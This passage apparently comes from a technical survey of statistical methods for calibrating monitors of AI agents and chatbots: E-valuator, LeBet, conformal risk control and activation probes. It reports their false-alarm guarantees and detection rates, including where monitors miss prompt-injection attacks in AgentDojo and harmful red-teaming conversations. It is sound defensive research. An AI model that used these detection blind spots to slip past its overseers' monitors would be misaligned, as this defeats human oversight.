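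Ties may explain the 28 points for the ranked raw scores. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote its probabilities as text, and if it mostly used a few round numbers, many successful runs would share the same lowest score. The threshold would then have to let all of those runs pass. Ties are rarer with the ratio because it combines scores from several steps. Caution in the rank rule can't explain the 28 points, because Sadhuka and colleagues used the same settings for both methods.

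This also complicates the comparison of detection rates. Sadhuka and colleagues take the gap between 36% and 78% as evidence for the density ratio, but the two methods have very different false-alarm rates. The raw verifier and the ranked raw scores both put a threshold on a run's lowest success score. Choosing randomly between the two thresholds for each run, with a 40% chance of using the raw verifier's, would give a false-alarm rate of about 31% and a detection rate of about 55%. On that estimate, the ratio accounts for slightly more than half of the 42-point gap, and the difference in false-alarm rates accounts for the rest.

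On all six datasets, E-valuator kept its false-alarm rate within every target and had the highest detection rate, or tied for it, among the methods that met the targets. A later test on harmful text, described in the next section, casts doubt on this advantage. E-valuator also detected failures earlier. On HotpotQA at the 40% target, it took an average of 3.2 steps in failing runs, compared with 4.3 for the ranked raw scores.

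The savings from stopping early were less impressive. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy (49% instead of 57%). The raw, recalibrated and ranked verifiers needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But an operator who refused a random 16% of the tasks would also use 84% of the tokens and keep 84% of the accuracy. In the best case Sadhuka and colleagues mention, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

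Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first action. The verifier may have been responding to hard problems as much as to mistakes in the reasoning.

To see how much data the method needs, they varied the size of the calibration set on MATH, which has 5,000 runs. With only 100 labelled runs, the false-alarm and detection rates varied more from split to split, but the false-alarm rate stayed within the target. At a 10% target, this control is trivial because the monitor never fires. That target requires 49 successful runs in the half used for ranking, and only about 28 would land there. Replacing the logistic regression with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, hardly changed the results.

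### From wrong answers to harm

Sadhuka and colleagues suggest early detection of harmful runs as a future use. The false-alarm guarantee would apply unchanged, because the threshold depends only on benign runs.

The ratio is harder to transfer because its classifiers also need harmful runs to learn from. On MATH, 43% of runs failed, so a few hundred labelled runs included plenty of successes and failures. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a few hundred runs from live traffic would probably include no harmful ones, and the operator would have to stage attacks or write harmful examples. If these differ from real ones, detection gets worse, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

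The target false-alarm rates would also have to be much lower. Sadhuka and colleagues highlight results for targets between 30% and 50%, but a monitor that blocks ordinary users needs a target of roughly 0.1%.

### LeBet: betting on readable rules

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier and the classifiers with simple rules about events in the run, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions occur in the last 50 steps". The monitor fires at each step where any of its rules holds. The method, LeBet, stops a run only after the monitor has fired on a large enough share of the run's steps.

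It measures this with a betting statistic. Let X_s be 1 if the monitor fires at step s and 0 otherwise. The operator sets a reference rate r and a stake λ, and computes

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-r+re^{\lambda}}.$$

This is the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the monitor will fire more often than the rate r. If the monitor fires with probability r at each step, the average factor is 1 and the game is fair. If it fires less often, the gambler loses money on average. In both cases, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

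In their experiment, r was 0.78, λ was about 0.328 and α was 1%, so a run's wealth had to reach 100 to raise an alarm. Each step on which the monitor fires multiplies the wealth by about 1.065. Each step on which it doesn't fire multiplies the wealth by about 0.77, which cancels the gains from roughly four firing steps. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the wealth can't reach 100 before step 73, although the settings nominally allowed an alarm from step 50.

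#### What the guarantee assumes

The monitor's chance of firing depends on what has happened so far, so it won't stay at or below r in every successful run. Chen and colleagues therefore use a weaker assumption. At each step they take the chance of firing given the run so far, and average it over all steps up to that point. For all but a share ε₀ of successful runs, this average must stay at or below r throughout the period when the monitor can stop a run. The false-alarm rate is then at most

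$$\alpha + \varepsilon_0.$$

With α at 1% and ε₀ at 10%, the nominal limit is 11%.

Rules learned from past runs may still not satisfy the assumption on new ones. E-valuator addresses this by using separate runs to set the threshold. LeBet uses the same runs to learn the rules and to set r, which requires two further assumptions. First, successful runs must be exchangeable with one another, including the next run and a number of runs that the operator hasn't observed, and the same must hold for failing runs, though the runs need not be independent. Second, the learning must be stable, meaning that replacing training runs with others from the same group rarely changes the monitor's average chances of firing by much.

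The guarantee is weak when there is little data. The experiment had only 34 successful training runs. With that many runs and an ε₀ of 10%, the theorem's formula can't certify a false-alarm rate below about 27% at 95% confidence, even if the rules are perfectly stable. If the operator instead held back 17 of those runs and used their highest score as the threshold, the binomial rank rule would certify a rate of about 16% at the same confidence, provided the runs were independent. But the rules would then have only half as many successful runs to learn from.

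#### Results on SWE-bench Lite

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks from real software projects. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. A language model helped propose 5,356 possible conditions, and a search over these produced seven rules.

| | Training runs | Test runs |
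|---|---|---|
| Successful runs stopped | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Failing runs stopped | 46 of 146 (31.5%) | 29 of 98 (29.6%) |
| Tokens saved | 38.8% | 34.5% |

The false-alarm rate of 13.64% (3 of 22 successful runs) is above the nominal 11%, but 22 runs are too few to show a violation. If the true rate were exactly 11%, three or more false alarms would occur 44% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 35%.

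The test is also too small to establish that the monitor can distinguish failures from successes. Stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would stop three or fewer of the successful ones about 10% of the time. Among the runs that LeBet did not stop, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without a monitor.

In one false alarm that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had to change the default permissions that the web framework Django gives to uploaded files. It edited the setting at step 19 and went on testing and searching until LeBet stopped it at step 73. For comparison, they show a failing run in which the agent kept repeating an edit that failed because the text to be replaced wasn't found. The monitor had fired at every step of both runs, so both reached a wealth of 102.57 at step 73.

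An engineer can read the rules to look for the cause. One of the two rules active when LeBet stopped the Django run applies only if there are fewer than two repeated actions in the first 50 steps. A lack of repetition is thus treated as a sign of failure, even though another of the seven rules treats repeated failed actions that way.

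## One threshold for a whole conversation: risk control on harmful text

E-valuator trains a classifier for every step so that it can combine a run's scores. In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested a much simpler monitor against it. Their monitor checks a safety signal at each step, where high values mean safe, and raises an alarm the first time the signal drops below one fixed threshold λ. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation.

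As with the highest suspicion scores in the previous section, the operator needs only one number from each safe calibration conversation, its lowest signal.

### Conformal risk control

To set λ, Schirmer and colleagues use a rule from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For each candidate threshold, the operator finds the share of the n safe calibration conversations that would trigger an alarm, written R̂(λ). They then take the highest λ for which

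$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1/(n+1) counts the next, unseen conversation as a false alarm. With 999 safe conversations and a 1% target, at most nine may trigger an alarm, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. The rank rule gives the same answer, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the two rules always agree when each case counts as either 0 or 1.

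Conformal risk control also works for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose an alarm cuts off a reply, and the operator wants to limit the average share of a safe reply that users lose. A false alarm halfway through a reply counts as a loss of 0.5. With 999 safe replies and a 1% target, the losses can total at most nine, which allows about 18 false alarms if they come halfway through on average.

The proof needs the loss to be monotone, which here means that raising λ never reduces it. If the operator could also see the next safe conversation, they could compute λ′, the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 conversations is at most α.

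1. The next conversation's loss is at most 1. At the operator's chosen threshold, the average over all n + 1 is therefore at most α, so this threshold can't be higher than λ′.
2. Because the loss is monotone, the next conversation's loss at the chosen threshold is no greater than its loss at λ′.
3. The order of the n + 1 conversations doesn't affect λ′. If they are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ equals their average loss, which is at most α.

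The false-alarm loss is monotone, since a higher threshold can only add alarms, but other losses may not be. For example, the text filter that replaced risky tokens sometimes turned a safe reply into a harmful one, so a stricter filter could produce harm that a looser one would not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can fail for non-monotone losses, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the original loss is nearly monotone.

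*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. A monotone loss keeps the chosen threshold stable when one example is added or removed, and that stability gives the guarantee. For non-monotone losses, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds the risk's excess over the target by a term of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n is the number of examples. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples, that term is about 7 percentage points before any constant factor, which would far exceed a 1% target.

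### The high-probability version

Conformal risk control gives a guarantee that holds on average. For one that holds with high probability, Schirmer and colleagues follow *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). For each threshold, the operator computes an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate that holds with probability 1 − δ, then picks the highest threshold whose limit is at most α.

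It may seem risky to try hundreds of thresholds when each limit can fail with probability δ. But only one of them matters. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true false-alarm rate is exactly α. If the operator chose a threshold with a higher true rate, it would lie above λ*. The limit at λ* would then also have been at most α, since the limits rise with the threshold, and the limit at λ* is too low with probability at most δ. (This version of the argument assumes that the true rate changes continuously with the threshold, but Bates and colleagues say that small changes remove the assumption.)

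Schirmer and colleagues calculate the limit with the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing k or fewer false alarms among n safe conversations, where k/n is below r, is at most the smaller of

$$e^{-n\,h(k/n,\;r)} \quad\text{and}\quad e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,r) \le k\big),$$

where h(t, r) = t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r)) and Bin(n, r) is the number of false alarms in n independent conversations. The first expression is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second, due to Vidmantas Bentkus, multiplies the exact binomial probability by e, or about 2.72. To check a threshold, the operator sets r to α and sees whether the smaller expression is below δ.

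The extra factor is unnecessary for false alarms because their number follows a binomial distribution exactly. The operator can use the binomial probability itself, as in the stricter rank rule. Suppose four of 999 safe conversations trigger an alarm, the target is 1%, and δ is 5%. The threshold passes with the exact binomial probability, which is 2.9%, but fails with the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, whose two expressions are 9.6% and 7.8%.

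| Rule, with 999 safe conversations | 1% target: alarms allowed | Average true rate | 5% target: alarms allowed | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (average guarantee) | 9 | 1.0% | 49 | 5.0% |
| Exact binomial, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% | 38 | 3.9% |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus, 95% confidence | 3 | 0.4% | 35 | 3.6% |
| Simple Hoeffding, 95% confidence | none | none | 11 | 1.2% |

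(The last row uses the version of Hoeffding's inequality from the section on moments. At a 1% target it rejects even a threshold with no alarms at all. The average rates assume no ties.)

The looser bound allows one fewer alarm at the 1% target and three fewer at the 5% target. At the smallest sample sizes it matches the exact limit, because with k = 0 the first expression equals (1 − r)ⁿ, the exact binomial probability. So the minimum for a 1% target at 95% confidence is still 299 safe conversations. The difference is small, but there is no reason to use the looser bound. Bates and colleagues say that for losses of 0 or 1 the exact binomial limit "should always be used".

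The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound was designed for fractional losses, such as the share of a reply that is lost, but it can still be very loose for them because it doesn't account for how little the losses vary. Bates and colleagues instead recommend a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that treats the calibration losses as a series of bets and uses Ville's inequality.

### Tests on mathematics and harmful text

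Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors using the same signal and calibration data. Two apply a single threshold, set by conformal risk control or by the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. The other two are versions of E-valuator. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when the estimated density ratio reaches 1/α, and the "PAC" version takes its threshold from ranked calibration runs. They ran each comparison ten times, with targets from 5% to 50%.

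The mathematics experiment tested two models on the MATH problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. The signal came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to judge each step of a solution. A false alarm here is a flag on a correct solution.

FineHarm consists of single exchanges with a chatbot. Its signal came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model fine-tuned on FineHarm's training data to detect harm token by token. The other harm dataset contains conversations in which people hired by Anthropic tried over several turns to get harmful answers from a model, and it rates how well each attack succeeded. Its signal was the probability that Llama Guard, Meta's general-purpose safety classifier, assigned to "safe" given the conversation up to the current turn.

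Three of the four monitors kept their false-alarm guarantees throughout, but the anytime version of E-valuator exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% targets. The cause was probably error in the estimated density ratio, which Mistral's low success rate may have made worse by leaving few correct solutions to learn from. This version also had the highest detection rate at small targets, but that isn't an advantage when the extra alarms exceed the limit.

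On MATH, the Hoeffding-Bentkus threshold and the PAC version of E-valuator detected about equally many wrong solutions. Conformal risk control detected more than the Hoeffding-Bentkus threshold, as expected from its weaker guarantee. The single thresholds did best on FineHarm, with detection close to 100%. On the red-teaming conversations, the PAC version of E-valuator did best.

Schirmer and colleagues plot detection rates and delays as curves. The education company DeepLearning.AI gives figures for a 20% target in *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about their work. Delay is the average share of its full text that a model had produced when the alarm came, counting only the bad cases that the monitor caught.

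| Test, at a 20% target | Conformal risk control: caught | Delay | E-valuator: caught | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | 80% | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 40% | 76% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 14% | 99.5% | 14% |
| Red teaming | 32% | 26% | 54% | 55% |

The article's detection rates agree with what Schirmer and colleagues write about their curves, but its delays fit less well. Schirmer and colleagues write that on MATH the single thresholds fire after about half the solution and E-valuator fires "much later". They also report a shorter delay for the single thresholds on FineHarm, where the article gives equal delays. The article wrongly calls FineHarm multi-turn and doesn't specify which version of E-valuator it means. Its figures are best treated as approximate.

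Even so, 32% on red teaming is a poor result. Conformal risk control uses nearly all of the permitted false-alarm rate when there are few ties, so this monitor probably flagged close to 20% of the safe conversations. Flagging conversations at random at that rate would have caught about 20% of the harmful ones.

The task was unusually hard because the "safe" conversations in this dataset are failed attacks. Llama Guard had to separate them from successful ones, and a hostile request may lower its signal even when the model refuses. The same threshold might flag far fewer safe conversations in ordinary traffic, but the guarantee doesn't cover that traffic.

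A 20% target is also far above the roughly 0.1% needed for a monitor that blocks ordinary users, and none of the tests used a target below 5%.

### Why E-valuator's authors found the opposite

Sadhuka and colleagues had concluded that a single threshold was much weaker, catching fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator on HotpotQA. On MATH at a 30% target, E-valuator detected failures after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that the two methods detected failures similarly well on MATH and that the single threshold raised alarms earlier. A faulty reimplementation of E-valuator probably doesn't explain the difference, because Schirmer and colleagues discussed the method with two of its authors.

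The signals differed more than the methods. On HotpotQA, ties among the verifier's scores probably kept the single threshold's false-alarm rate well below the permitted level. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues used an older step-judging model, Math-Shepherd, as the signal. With the newer Qwen model instead, the monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a target false-alarm rate near 30%.

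A single threshold uses only the lowest reading, which is enough if one reading can reliably identify harm. A token-level classifier trained on the right kind of harm can provide such a reading. If every reading is noisy, the operator needs to combine several. In the earlier example, where low readings came at 40% of the steps in failing runs and 10% in successful ones, a single threshold either never fires or fires at the first low reading, which flags 65% of successful ten-step runs. A monitor that fires only after four low readings flags 1.3% of successful runs and still catches 62% of failing ones. Llama Guard's readings on the red-teaming conversations may be similarly noisy, which would explain why E-valuator did better there.

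The two teams also measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues leave missed cases out of the delay, so a monitor can look fast because it catches only the cases that are obvious early. Suppose E-valuator caught the same 32% of red-teaming conversations as the single threshold, equally early, and another 22% near the end. If those extra alarms came after 97% of the conversation on average, its overall delay would be the reported 55%, even though it was no slower on any conversation that both monitors caught. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average run length in failing runs, which probably counts a missed run at its full length, so missing more runs makes a monitor look slower.

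This can't explain the MATH results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both methods caught about the same share there, but the single threshold fired after 40% of the solution instead of 49%, so it does seem faster on that test.

The comparison at 20% also slightly favours conformal risk control, because its average guarantee lets it use more of the permitted false-alarm rate than a high-probability guarantee would. The calibration method is therefore unlikely to explain why it did worse on red teaming. Comparing the Hoeffding-Bentkus threshold with the PAC version is fairer, and those two performed equally well on MATH.

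The results support starting with a single threshold when the signal is strong. Setting it requires no harmful examples, and all the safe calibration data can be used for it. E-valuator is worth trying when the signal is weak, if the operator has enough harmful examples to train its classifiers. But another of Schirmer and colleagues' tests shows that the history may not help even when the signal is weak.

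### What no threshold can repair

That test replaced the Qwen signal on Mistral's solutions with one that takes almost no extra computation. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the new signal was the logarithm of the lowest probability in each step, so an unusually uncertain token made the step look unsafe. At a target near 30%, detection fell from above 90% to around 50% for all four monitors, including both versions of E-valuator. A measure based on the model's full distribution over possible tokens did no better.

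The false-alarm guarantee is as valid for this signal as for the better one. An operator worried about misses could instead guarantee a limit on missed detections. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same rules can do this if the threshold is set using unsafe conversations and made as low as the limit on misses allows. The false-alarm rate then depends on the signal, and they found it was high when they allowed few misses.

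Limiting missed attacks can mean blocking most ordinary requests, as Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?*. He had 23 language models and safety classifiers score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. The set contained 97 ordinary user requests and 35 injected goals, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email to hijack the agent. Gemma-2-9B, set to miss at most 10% of the injected goals, missed 1% and blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. At a 5% target, all 23 blocked everything, because each calibration set was half the data and contained only about 17 injected goals, while the rule needs at least 19 at that target.

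Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a later version of the classifier in the red-teaming test. On a small set of agent actions he had put together, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On AgentDojo it wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary requests but caught only 54% of the injected goals. There were 35 of those goals, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%, but the drop is still large given that the false-block rate barely changed. Ray attributes the drop to Llama Guard 3 being trained to recognise harmful content, when an injected instruction to forward some emails may contain nothing harmful.

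A better threshold rule can't recover the missed attacks. Ray applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to show that, for any permitted miss rate, no rule, ensemble or wrapper has fewer false blocks than a test based on the ratio of the two likelihoods, given the same information. E-valuator's density ratio is an attempt to estimate this best test from the whole sequence of readings, so it can beat a threshold on the lowest reading, but it can't extract information that the readings don't contain.

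Another of Ray's experiments isolates such a gap. He built 123 pairs of agent actions in which the action and all the text were identical, and only the source of the instruction differed: the user in one case, untrusted tool output in the other. A monitor that receives only the action must give both the same score, so it does no better than chance at ranking the unauthorised one as riskier. When Ray added the source to the input, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs correctly 96.7% of the time (counting ties as half), but a 3-billion-parameter model did so only 56.1% of the time.

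## Activation probes on agents: the right unit and enough data

An activation probe, like the one in the text filter, is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model produces these anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

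Researchers usually summarise a probe's quality by its AUROC. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026), Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud examines what else an operator needs to base an alarm rule on a probe.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, introduced earlier as the chance that a random harmful output outscores a random benign one, counts ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{harm}} > S_{\text{benign}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{harm}} = S_{\text{benign}}).$$

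The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. Because AUROC does not depend on the base rate, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a paper on probes for faulty tool calls, treats it as a reliable way to compare models that make errors at different rates.

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every threshold. This area equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator with a 5% false-alarm target can use only the leftmost twentieth of the curve.

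Suppose 6% of benign outputs score above every harmful output, and the other 94% score below every harmful output. The AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful output also flags at least 6% of the benign ones, so the monitor can't catch any harmful outputs if its false-alarm rate is capped at 5%.

More generally, let d be the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of α. The curve is no higher than d to the left of α and no higher than 1 to the right, so AUROC is at most αd + (1 − α). Rearranging gives

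$$d \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}.$$

At a 5% false-alarm target, an AUROC of 0.957 guarantees a detection rate of only 14%, and an AUROC of 0.95 or less guarantees no detection. At a 0.1% target, the AUROC must exceed 0.999 to guarantee any detection.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probe they selected had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. They conclude that it could not work alone where false alarms affect users but could act as a first filter.

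The AUROC also depends on which benign examples the researchers choose. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe a probe for malicious instructions shown to a computer-use agent. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 against clean steps but 0.489, no better than chance, against steps with scrambled text. It had apparently learned to detect unusual text, malicious or not.

Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate is more useful. Cunningham and colleagues set every probe and classifier to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then compared how many attacks got through.

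### From one step to a whole task

The false-alarm rate also depends on the alarm unit, because false alarms add up over repeated checks, as in the 50-step example for E-valuator. In general, if a monitor checks a benign task n times, and each check has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the chance of no alarm is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Without independence, the rate can be anywhere between two limits:

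$$p \le \text{false-alarm rate per task} \le \min(1,\,np).$$

The rate is at least p, because the first check alone flags that share of benign tasks, and at most np, because adding up the n rates counts every flagged task at least once. It equals p when every check flags the same tasks and np when no task gets more than one alarm.

The first three columns below show how a 5% false-alarm rate per step compounds over a task. The last two show how many benign tasks an operator needs to keep the rate per task at 5%, with a guarantee that holds on average.

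| Steps | Rate per task, if steps are independent | Highest possible rate | Benign tasks needed, dividing the target by the steps | Benign tasks needed, using each task's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 25% | 99 | 19 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50% | 199 | 19 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 100% | 399 | 19 |

More test data on individual steps can't narrow the range between the two limits. The operator has to group the steps by task and count how many benign tasks get an alarm.

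Gao points out that an agent may run the same task several times, and a reviewer may then handle all the runs as one case. The operator has to choose the unit that matches how the system uses its reviewers' time.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the run as the unit. Its monitor reads an agent's actions and tool results rather than its activations, and its threshold is set on successful runs to target a 10% false-alarm rate. Averaged over several warning horizons, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81% to 100%, but their alarms came just before the run ended. Per-run detection rates should therefore be reported with a measure of delay.

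### The cost of dividing the target

For an average guarantee, dividing the target false-alarm rate α by the number of steps n requires n/α − 1 benign runs, while ranking each run's highest score requires 1/α − 1. The gap is larger when the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence, which allows a failure probability δ of 5%. With ten steps and a 5% target, dividing both α and δ by ten requires 1,058 benign runs, compared with 59 when using the highest scores.

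Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step, and they wanted to stop it when it was about to reproduce a training image. Their model took 18 steps, so dividing a 5% false-alarm target across the steps required 359 benign trajectories, and they had 383. Ranking each trajectory's highest score required only 19.

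Both methods caught more than 99% of the copies with each of the two signals tested. Dividing the target among the 18 steps gave false-alarm rates of 2.1% and 1.7%, compared with 4.4% and 5.0% when using the highest scores. If the steps had been independent, dividing would have given about 4.6%, so the rates fell below the target almost entirely because neighbouring steps raised alarms on the same images.

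Dividing the target delayed the alarm because it left some of the allowed false alarms unused. With one signal, the average noise level at the alarm was 4.9 with the divided target and 7.7 with the highest scores. A higher noise level means an earlier alarm, when less of the image has formed.

### Gao's four tests

Gao applies the binomial rank rule at 95% confidence to the highest score in each benign unit. If there are too few benign units to set a finite threshold, the monitor abstains, and Gao reports no false-alarm rate because a rate of zero would be meaningless.

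The four settings have different targets:

- MUP uses data from McKenzie and colleagues, and the monitor predicts whether an input is high-stakes.
- In LASR, it predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. A false alarm is a flag on a request that the model goes on to answer.
- In AgentDojo, an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
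- In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a browser agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

For MUP and LASR, the table shows monitors that combine activations with features of the text. The other rows show activations alone.

| Setting | Benign units for calibration | AUROC | 5% target: flagged | Caught | 10% target: flagged | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
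| MUP | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average of all tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | abstains | abstains | abstains | abstains |

(The 0.922 is for single attempts, while every other AgentDojo figure is for cases of up to ten attempts.)

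Gao decided in advance that a useful alarm rule should catch at least 80% at both targets, a threshold Gao describes as specific to this project. No rule met it, for reasons that differed by setting. Gao groups these reasons into three bottlenecks: too few benign units, too little separation between the highest benign scores and the harmful ones, and a mismatch between calibration and test.

### Too few benign units

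A large set of agent steps can contain few independent examples. In ST-WebAgentBench, the test runs alone had 2,237 steps, but many runs were variants of the same task, so Gao counts each task template as one unit. That left 23 benign units for calibration. At 95% confidence, a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 59 benign units and a 10% target requires at least 29, so the monitor abstained at both.

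The operator could still set the threshold at the highest of the 23 benign scores, which certifies a false-alarm rate of at most about 12.2% at 95% confidence. Abstaining is correct for the guarantee that Gao chose, but 23 units are enough to meet both targets under an average guarantee, so the same data would have produced a working monitor.

A shortage of data also explains part of the MUP result. With 69 benign inputs, the rule has to use the highest benign score as the threshold for a 5% target, because it needs 93 inputs before it can allow even one score above the threshold. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold averages only 1.4%. The threshold for the 10% target flagged just 2.3% of benign test inputs and caught 74.2% of the high-stakes ones, so a threshold that flagged 5% of these benign inputs would have caught at least 74.2%. The small calibration set, rather than the probe,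 is why the threshold for the 5% target caught only 64.2%.

### Too little separation

LASR had 372 benign units, which allowed a threshold with a false-alarm rate closer to the target. With activations alone, the certified threshold for a 5% target caught 71.9% of refusals. An ordinary threshold with no 95% guarantee caught 74.8%, so more calibration data could recover a few points at most. The other missed refusals score too close to the highest-scoring requests that the model answers.

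A better probe could help, but AUROC may be a poor way to choose one. In an exploratory test, Gao optimized a LASR monitor only for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the monitor flagged fewer benign requests. When Gao used the same approach with a 5% target, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version, so the improvement may be partly luck.

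A fixed model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information that the input lacks. An unlimited classifier given the same input could reproduce any rule based on the activations. Ray's limit on what a monitor can infer from its input therefore applies to probes too.

A probe may find a pattern that a simple text classifier misses. At the 5% target, adding activations raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on MUP and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. The MUP text monitor was easy to beat because it used only the words in the input. The LASR text monitor also used predictions from a larger language model, so the improvement there is more convincing. On AgentDojo, where the text monitor had similar extra information, adding activations did not improve detection at either target.

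The AgentDojo probe that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% false-alarm target it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases and flagged none of the 75 benign ones. The threshold came from the second-highest benign calibration score, and no test case scored above it. This alarm rule was useless, but a lower threshold might have caught some unsafe cases while keeping the actual false-alarm rate within 5%.

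### A mismatch between calibration and test

The last-token probe instead raised too many false alarms. For a 10% target, its threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign calibration scores, which a new benign case should exceed about 5% of the time. That would be about four of the 75 benign test cases, but 14 (18.7%) exceeded it. The combined monitor and the text monitor each flagged 15 (20%).

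Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one source. Gao concludes that the two sets differ, even though the model, probe and software were frozen.

Another explanation is that the cases were not independent. An AgentDojo case combines a user's request with an attacker's goal, and Gao's calibration and test sets share no requests. The benchmark has 97 user requests and Gao's split contains 583 cases, so the 119 calibration cases probably came from about 20 requests. Cases that share a request are likely to get similar scores. The test results fit this: no benign test case scored above the second-highest calibration score, but 14 fell between it and the fifth-highest.

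If the request is the right independent unit, Gao had about 20 units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target. The monitor should then have abstained here too, and the excess false alarms could be due to chance. Telling these explanations apart would require a test with many more requests.

The false-alarm rate also varied by type of task. At the 5% target, the text monitor raised two false alarms, both in tasks set in the messaging app Slack, so its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. All the unsafe cases that the monitors caught at that target were also in Slack tasks.

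### Ten attempts as one case

In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts could therefore count as both a false alarm and a detection. Of the 82 cases that reached the monitoring point, 31 had both kinds of attempt.

This unit suits a system that retries tasks and sends every attempt to the same reviewer, but not an agent that runs each task once or a monitor that stops all further attempts at the first alarm.

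The number of attempts per case changed the results considerably. With one attempt per case and a recalibrated threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm target. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. More attempts give each benign case more chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold. Unsafe cases get more chances too, but here this did not make up for the higher threshold.

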